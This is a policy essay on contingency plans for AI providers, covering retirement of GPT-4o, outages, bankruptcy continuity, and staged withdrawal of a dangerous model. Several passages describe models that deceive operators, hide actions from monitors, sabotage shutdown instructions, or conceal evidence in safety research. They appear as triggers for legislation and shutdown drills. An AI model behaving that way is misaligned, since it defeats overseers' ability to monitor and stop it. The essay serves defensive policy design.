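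OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. The company said that by then only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse the decision. Six months of overlap had given most people time to switch models on their own, which is an argument for withdrawing a model gradually if it isn't dangerous.

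Most of these users did not rely on GPT-4o for a critical function, and they immediately had a replacement that was more capable by most measures. They pushed to have GPT-4o restored out of attachment and habit. Regulators who judged dependence only by essential services would miss this source of pressure, but an official who wanted to withdraw a popular chatbot might well face the same complaints from voters.

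### Outages

Outages test dependence without warning, but usually end within a day. Three large ones in 2025 affected AI services in different ways:

| Outage | Approximate length | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, June 10 | More than 12 hours | About a third of ChatGPT requests failed at the worst point |
| Amazon Web Services, October 20 | 15 hours | Trouble at thousands of companies, including the AI search firm Perplexity |
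| Cloudflare, November 18 | 3 hours at its worst | ChatGPT, Claude and X all became hard to reach |

OpenAI's outage began when a routine software update disconnected many of its servers. Most requests still got through, but the service was slow and unreliable. Amazon's outage reached much further because many unrelated companies rent its computers. Ookla, which tracks outages, counted more than 17 million user reports. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million.

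Even the higher figure is small for a failure on that scale. It leaves out uninsured losses, and many policies don't cover the first several hours. More importantly, people can put off a lot of work for a day if they expect the service to come back. They can't do that if a model is gone permanently, so multiplying the cost of a one-day outage by 30 would be a poor estimate of the cost of losing it for a month.

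### Losing several providers at once

In all the withdrawals, users could switch to another model. Nobody has yet had to go more than a few hours without several leading providers at once.

The Cloudflare outage came closest, because OpenAI and Anthropic both used Cloudflare to direct and protect traffic to their websites. One faulty file at Cloudflare made both rivals hard to reach at the same time, though their models were unaffected. In June 2024, Claude and Perplexity had trouble on the same morning as ChatGPT. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overloaded the alternatives, but nobody confirmed it.

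If several providers failed for weeks, many users would have to fall back on people. Sankar gave an idea of what that could mean for the military. Planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, he said, whereas one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, the old method took

50 × 2 × 40 = 4,000 hours of work,

a thousand times as much. Sankar's company sells the software, so the comparison may be generous. But if it is even roughly right, the military could return to the old method quickly only if it had kept the 50 planners. With ten of them, the same work would take ten weeks.

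## What a living will for an AI provider would contain

A living will for an AI provider would need two plans, one to keep a bankrupt provider's model running until a buyer takes over or customers have moved elsewhere, and one to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. Both plans would start from the same list of who relies on the model and for what.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for an AI provider's living will. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) comes close in one respect, since it suggests duties that rise with a system's importance, on the model of the rules for global banks. A start-up with ten customers would then not have to write a plan.

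Banks' experience suggests keeping the plans short. In a statement, the OCC, which supervises US national banks, complained of the "limited value" of bank living wills, and the FDIC is already cutting back the plans it requires.

### Rules that already exist

Parts of such a plan are already compulsory in finance. Under British rules, a supplier that the Treasury has designated as critical must prepare to end each systemic service in an orderly way, whatever the reason, and to transfer it to someone else where applicable. It must also be able to return customers' data. In the EU, Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to write and test exit plans for technology that supports their critical functions, and to identify alternatives in advance.

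These rules work best when one firm leaves one supplier. Suppose 300 banks all name the same rival model as their alternative. Each bank's exit plan may pass its own test, but the rival may have enough spare computers for only 50 of them. A supervisor would have to add the plans together to notice the shortfall. The rules also cover only finance. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes requiring hospitals and utilities, as well as banks, to be able to keep their services going without AI.

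AI developers have promised much less. Perez finds that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying development or withholding a release, but do not commit the companies to being able to stop a model that is already running. Microsoft, in its standard, does ask its developers to describe how they would roll back a system and how long that would take.

Ordinary model retirements are better organized. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI emails customers before it retires a model, and Amazon's cloud business helps customers migrate. But these procedures assume that customers have time to move and that the provider is still there to help.

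### Keeping a bankrupt provider's model running

The provider would begin by listing its critical customers. It can see which direct customers use the model most, but it may not know about a hospital that uses the model through another firm's software, so software firms would have to pass this information along. For each critical function, the list should include how long the customer could manage without the model, what it would use instead, and an emergency contact who can be reached at any hour.

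The plan also needs money that creditors can't take. The imaginary provider in the earlier bankruptcy example spent $30 billion a year on running its models for customers. Six months of that would be $15 billion, a lot to leave idle. But if critical customers account for a tenth of the usage, serving only them for six months costs

10% × $30 billion × 6/12 = $1.5 billion.

Customers would keep paying, so the reserve mainly has to cover the first weeks, when nervous suppliers may want cash in advance. Creditors will claim the money if it sits in the provider's ordinary bank account, so a separate trust for the customers' benefit would be safer. Prepaid computing time would also be safer, unless the cloud company fails too.

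Whoever takes over needs the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. The provider could leave a copy with a third party, as software makers sometimes do with their source code, though that copy would be a tempting target for thieves. The deposit also has to include the filters, the monitoring software and the tests. Perez explains that Claude Fable 5 was the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model. A successor that received only the weights would get the dangerous abilities without the filters.

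The plan should also include the engineers' working records. The law firm Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* points out that internal messages and engineering records may be an AI company's most valuable assets in bankruptcy, although they never appear on its balance sheet. Other developers would pay for them as training data. Creditors might therefore sell the records separately from the model, so the plan should ensure that the new operator gets a copy first.

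What else the operator needs depends on how long it will be in charge. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that an organization with only a model's weights can keep using and adapting the model, but can't rebuild it with different data or a different design without a lot of extra work. This hardly matters for an operator in charge for six months, but a permanent owner with only the weights would eventually fall behind its rivals.

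Suppliers are less of a problem for an AI provider than for a bank. US bankruptcy law generally stops them from canceling a contract just because the customer has gone bankrupt, as long as it pays for what it uses from then on. The plan should identify the few computing contracts that would be enough to serve critical customers, so that the provider could drop many of the rest.

Finally, the living will would need a bridge operator, a company that runs the model temporarily, much as the FDIC's bridge company would run a failed bank. A cloud company that already sells access to the model could probably do this with the least preparation. Amazon would be an obvious choice for Claude, but it also owns a large stake in Anthropic and makes its own models, so it might use the job to keep the customers. Agreeing on a fixed term and a price limit beforehand would reduce the temptation.

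### Public clouds and separate data centers

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) focuses more on what the public should get out of an AI bankruptcy than on keeping the service running. After a crash, the companies that own data centers might have to sell buildings full of chips very cheaply, perhaps at court-ordered auctions. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, wants Congress to let federal research laboratories and state computing programs buy some of them for a public cloud. This could expand a federal pilot that gives researchers computing time. Ramzanali opposes bailouts and warns public bidders not to push up prices.

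This would come too late as an emergency measure, because a court may take months to reach an auction and a hospital may need its model the same night. But a public cloud that already existed could help a great deal. It would give critical customers somewhere to run the model that no rival or creditor owned, and it wouldn't have to be enormous if those customers account for only a tenth of usage.

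Ramzanali would also stop companies that develop AI from owning data centers, chip businesses or power plants. The proposal is modeled on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud, and Amazon's cloud business would split from the rest of the company and give up its stake in Anthropic. AI developers could still rent computers. The main purpose is to stop cloud and chip companies from subsidizing AI developers and so inflating the boom.

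Separating cloud companies from AI developers would make a living will easier in one way, because a cloud company with no shares in the failed developer and no model of its own would be a much more neutral bridge operator. But it would also leave every developer dependent on computers it doesn't own, so the contracts would matter more. Separation would do little about a dangerous model, because the model would be just as dangerous on rented machines.

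### How far would ordinary bankruptcy do?

Most of the bankruptcy plan would work under existing US law. An AI provider can keep operating while a court freezes its old debts, and the court can approve new loans that rank ahead of those debts and a sale of the whole business. An authority therefore doesn't need the power to seize the provider over a weekend.

A bankruptcy court can't provide cash or a trained operator on the first night, and it works mainly for the creditors. If they would get more by closing the service and selling the records, a judge may have little reason to refuse in order to protect a rural clinic that pays $200 a month. A duty to prepare the plan and fund the reserve, together with a public official who could represent critical users in court, would probably be enough to fill these gaps. It would be hard to justify an AI version of the FDIC's resolution powers by the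 gaps in bankruptcy alone.

### Withdrawing a dangerous model

Parts of the bankruptcy plan can undermine a shutdown, because a spare copy of the weights and a trained bridge operator make it easier for somebody to switch the model back on. A shutdown order therefore has to cover the spare copy too, and should freeze it rather than delete it because investigators will want to examine the model.

"Switching off the model" can mean several different things when the model is part of an agent, a program that uses the model to act on other systems. Perez identifies six places to stop one:

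| Where to stop it | Who usually controls it | What may carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's output | AI provider | Instructions it has already given |
| Connections to other systems | Customer | Attempts by another route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Customer or cloud company | The same program, restarted elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | AI provider | The agent's program, with actions under way |
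| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Effects outside the building |

None of these steps recalls an email or reverses a payment. The plan has to name the people who will look for such remaining effects. It also has to name the companies that must act together, because no single company controls all six places. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically fairly simple as long as the AI stays inside data centers. It also recommends fail-safes in power grids, stock markets and supply chains to limit the damage if a shutdown came too late.

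Perez also examined about 1,200 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. Where stopping it was possible in principle, the usual obstacle was a lack of technical means for agents and physical harms, and a lack of legal authority for most other harms. Two language models classified the incidents, so the shares are rough, but they suggest that a law giving officials the power to stop agents would achieve little unless companies also had to build the technical means to stop them.

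Each critical function needs a fallback that people have used. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists only on paper, for example because the company has dismissed the people who used to do the work. The provider can't create fallbacks for its customers, but it could refuse to serve a critical function until the customer shows that it has one. The provider's contracts also have to let it withdraw suddenly, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

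**The order of withdrawal.** Cutting off the public first and hospitals last may work against criminal users, but not against a model that deceives its operators. For a deceptive model, a better plan would remove the model's abilities before cutting off its users. Within minutes the model would lose the power to act without human approval. Over the next hours it would lose access to sensitive systems, and then it would stop answering. In the second hour, a nurse might still read the model's summary of a patient's notes, but the model could no longer change a prescription.

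A living will should specify its triggers in advance so that officials don't have to invent a standard when they act, as they more or less did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that officials were regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, goes furthest in specifying what would trigger government intervention. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a large provider to restrict or shut down a model after certain incidents. These include the model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

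Its triggers come too late. The incident has to have happened already, and outside a test. If government testers found that a model deceived its operators in every trial, the secretary could not use the emergency power until the model did the same in real use. A living will could respond earlier and more gently, for example:

| Evidence | Response |
| --- | --- |
| One credible test finds that the model hides its actions | No new critical uses; provider has 7 days to reply |
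| A second team gets the same result | Model loses the power to act without human approval |
| No working fix after 30 days | Withdrawal in the planned order |
| The model hides its actions in real use | Withdrawal starts within hours |

The deadlines copy the idea behind the 1991 rule on weak banks. Officials could still wait, but they would have to announce an exception rather than just ask for another test.

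**A body that can decide within hours.** The Kill Switch Act gives the decision to one official, who must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. That seems right for an emergency. The penalty is weak, though, at a maximum of $20 million a day. A provider with a turnover of $50 billion a year takes in

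$50 billion ÷ 365 = $137 million a day,

so it could pay the fine and keep about 85 percent of its revenue. The government could also take it to court.

Perez would extend emergency orders to the companies that run the computers. Each order would state the reasons for it and the conditions for the model's return, limit the disruption to other users, and expire after a short time unless officials showed that it was still necessary. Officials may find a ten-day order easier to sign than a permanent one. But a harmful model could return because somebody missed the renewal date, so any ban on high-stakes uses should last until an independent tester has approved the fix.

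A provider might also want to shut down its own model. The forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* advises AI companies to secure that option legally before they go public. It predicts that the US government would respond to a shutdown by demanding the weights, chips and research on national security grounds. If so, shutting down would transfer the danger without ending it, which is another reason to settle in advance who may hold a withdrawn model.

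**Compensation.** Customers will lose money through no fault of their own, but full compensation would give them less reason to prepare. An industry fund could pay only those that had tested a fallback in the past year. The provider itself may be unable to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argued that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups, leaving victims with only part of what they were owed. The largest developers have far more money now, but a shutdown would cut off their income just as the claims arrived. The reserve from the bankruptcy plan could then pay for moving critical customers instead of running the model.

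A living will would include shutdown drills, because people don't reliably use even a simple stop button. Perez describes an accident in February 2026, when a man's clothing caught in an escalator near Boston. Passengers walked by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he later died. A useful drill would cut off the AI model for a few hours, in one hospital or region at a time, and measure how long each fallback took to start. Staff at the provider and the regulator should practice too, including how to check that a shutdown order is genuine, since a criminal could do great damage with a fake one.

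### A payments firm loses its model

Shelby gives the example of a firm that replaces its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model, and cannot go back if it has scrapped the rules. Suppose a similar firm kept its rules and handles 100,000 payments an hour. An AI agent checks them all and leaves 60 doubtful ones an hour for people to review. Each reviewer can deal with six an hour, so the firm needs ten on duty. Another 50 employees have other jobs but practice reviewing one day a month.

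The old rules are cruder than the agent and hold back 2 percent of payments, or 2,000 an hour. About 15 percent of the payments they hold are for more than $1,000.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Hour 0 | The regulator orders the model's withdrawal because it hides its actions from monitors. The firm confirms the order by phone and cuts the agent's access. The old rules take over within minutes. |
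| Hour 1 | The firm tries to call in its reserve reviewers, but the staffing software runs on the same model. A manager finds the printed phone list. |
| Hour 2 | All 60 reviewers are at work. The firm releases held payments of $1,000 or less and checks only the larger ones. |
| Hour 10 | The reviewers have cleared the backlog. Other staff are still searching for bad payments that the agent approved earlier. |
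| Day 2 | A rival model is available, but nobody has yet tested it for the same fault. The firm stays with the old rules. |
| Week 3 | The regulator clears the rival. The firm runs it alongside the rules before relying on it. |

In the first two hours the rules hold 4,000 payments, of which 600 are large. The ten reviewers on duty take the large ones first and clear 120, leaving 480. From then on, 300 large payments arrive each hour and 60 reviewers can clear 360, so the backlog disappears after

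480 ÷ (360 − 300) = 8 hours.

Meanwhile 1,700 smaller payments an hour go through without a check. If 5 percent of them are fraudulent and the average loss is $80, the firm loses

1,700 × 5% × $80 = $6,800 an hour,

or about $163,000 a day. It could put up with that for weeks.

The reserve takes little staff time, since fifty people practicing one day a month use 600 working days a year, about as much as two or three full-time employees. Without these people, ten reviewers would face 300 large payments an hour and clear 60. If the firm had not kept the old rules, it would have to stop every payment or let them all through unchecked.

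A hospital network would have a harder time than a payments firm, which can put a price on its mistakes and accept the small ones. A hospital can't sort its patients that way. It might have to postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere, but if every hospital in the region uses the same model, there may be nowhere to send them. Hospitals therefore need regional plans in which some of them always use a different system.

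### Where the shutdown plan could fail

The obvious fallback for an AI model is another model, which may have the same fault. The easiest replacement is an older version from the same provider, but it was probably trained in much the same way. O'Brien and colleagues recommend withdrawing earlier versions too if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem. Rival companies' models are more independent, though they may share training methods.

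According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models, but companies that build on open-weight models inherit their flaws. These models are a good fallback if a provider goes bankrupt, but a doubtful one if its AI system has to be shut down.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee model groups of AI agents that all rely on the same underlying model. They find that variety among the agents can affect how a failure spreads, but the risk from the shared model falls only if somebody prevents the fault or removes the common dependence. The most critical functions therefore need at least one fallback without AI, even if it is slow. Sienicki and Sienicki add that fallbacks that look separate may still need the same communications or institutions.

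AI also has no agreed measure of danger comparable to a bank's capital ratio. That ratio is a flawed trigger, since failing banks overstate their capital, but supervisors know what they are trying to measure. Tests for deception in AI models are newer, and a provider can dispute any result.

It would be easier to measure whether a shutdown is possible. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that an AI system should never create dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown, and that if it does, its operators must fix this before it goes on with safety-relevant work. A regulator could turn that into a number. If a model supports 200 critical functions and 150 of them have passed a fallback test in the past year, its coverage is

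150 ÷ 200 = 75%.

If the figure fell below, say, 90 percent, the provider could not take on new critical customers. Nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous. Companies would have a reason to classify fewer functions as critical, so the regulator would have to check the list, but disputes over the list would be much easier to settle than disputes over what hidden goals a model might have.

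Another difficulty is that a US order may take away a model that other governments would have left running. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a long-standing European fear that a foreign company could withdraw access whenever it chose. The US order of June 2026 specifically targeted foreigners, so governments may suspect that a safety warning is really about trade or security.

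Voluntary cooperation may not be enough. Perez reports that when companies and internet authorities worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm from 2008, one participant complained that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Governments could at least agree on the triggers and share test results beforehand, as the Swiss authorities shared their resolution documents for Credit Suisse.

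The model may also run parts of the plan. The staffing software in the payments example is a harmless case, but it would be worse if a model helped decide whether it was itself safe. Perez points out that Anthropic, in its own policy, expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, at a stage when they might also be good at hiding evidence. Anthropic's policy is to require very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers a poor answer. The systems that transmit, authenticate and enforce a shutdown order should run without the model, as should the tests that might lead to such an order.

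Finally, good fallbacks may encourage people to rely on AI more. A hospital board that knows it can go back to paper may feel free to hand over another department. Shelby notes the related temptation to cut the human staff whom the fallback needs. In the earlier shutdown example, fallbacks removed 80 percent of a $200 billion cost. If people responded by tripling their reliance on the model, the cost would be

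3 × $200 billion × 20% = $120 billion,

which is still less than $200 billion. Reliance would have to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit. But that assumes the fallbacks still work at the larger scale. If they failed, the cost would be $600 billion, three times what it would have been if nobody had felt safe enough to expand. A fallback test therefore has to expire whenever a customer gives the model substantially more to do.
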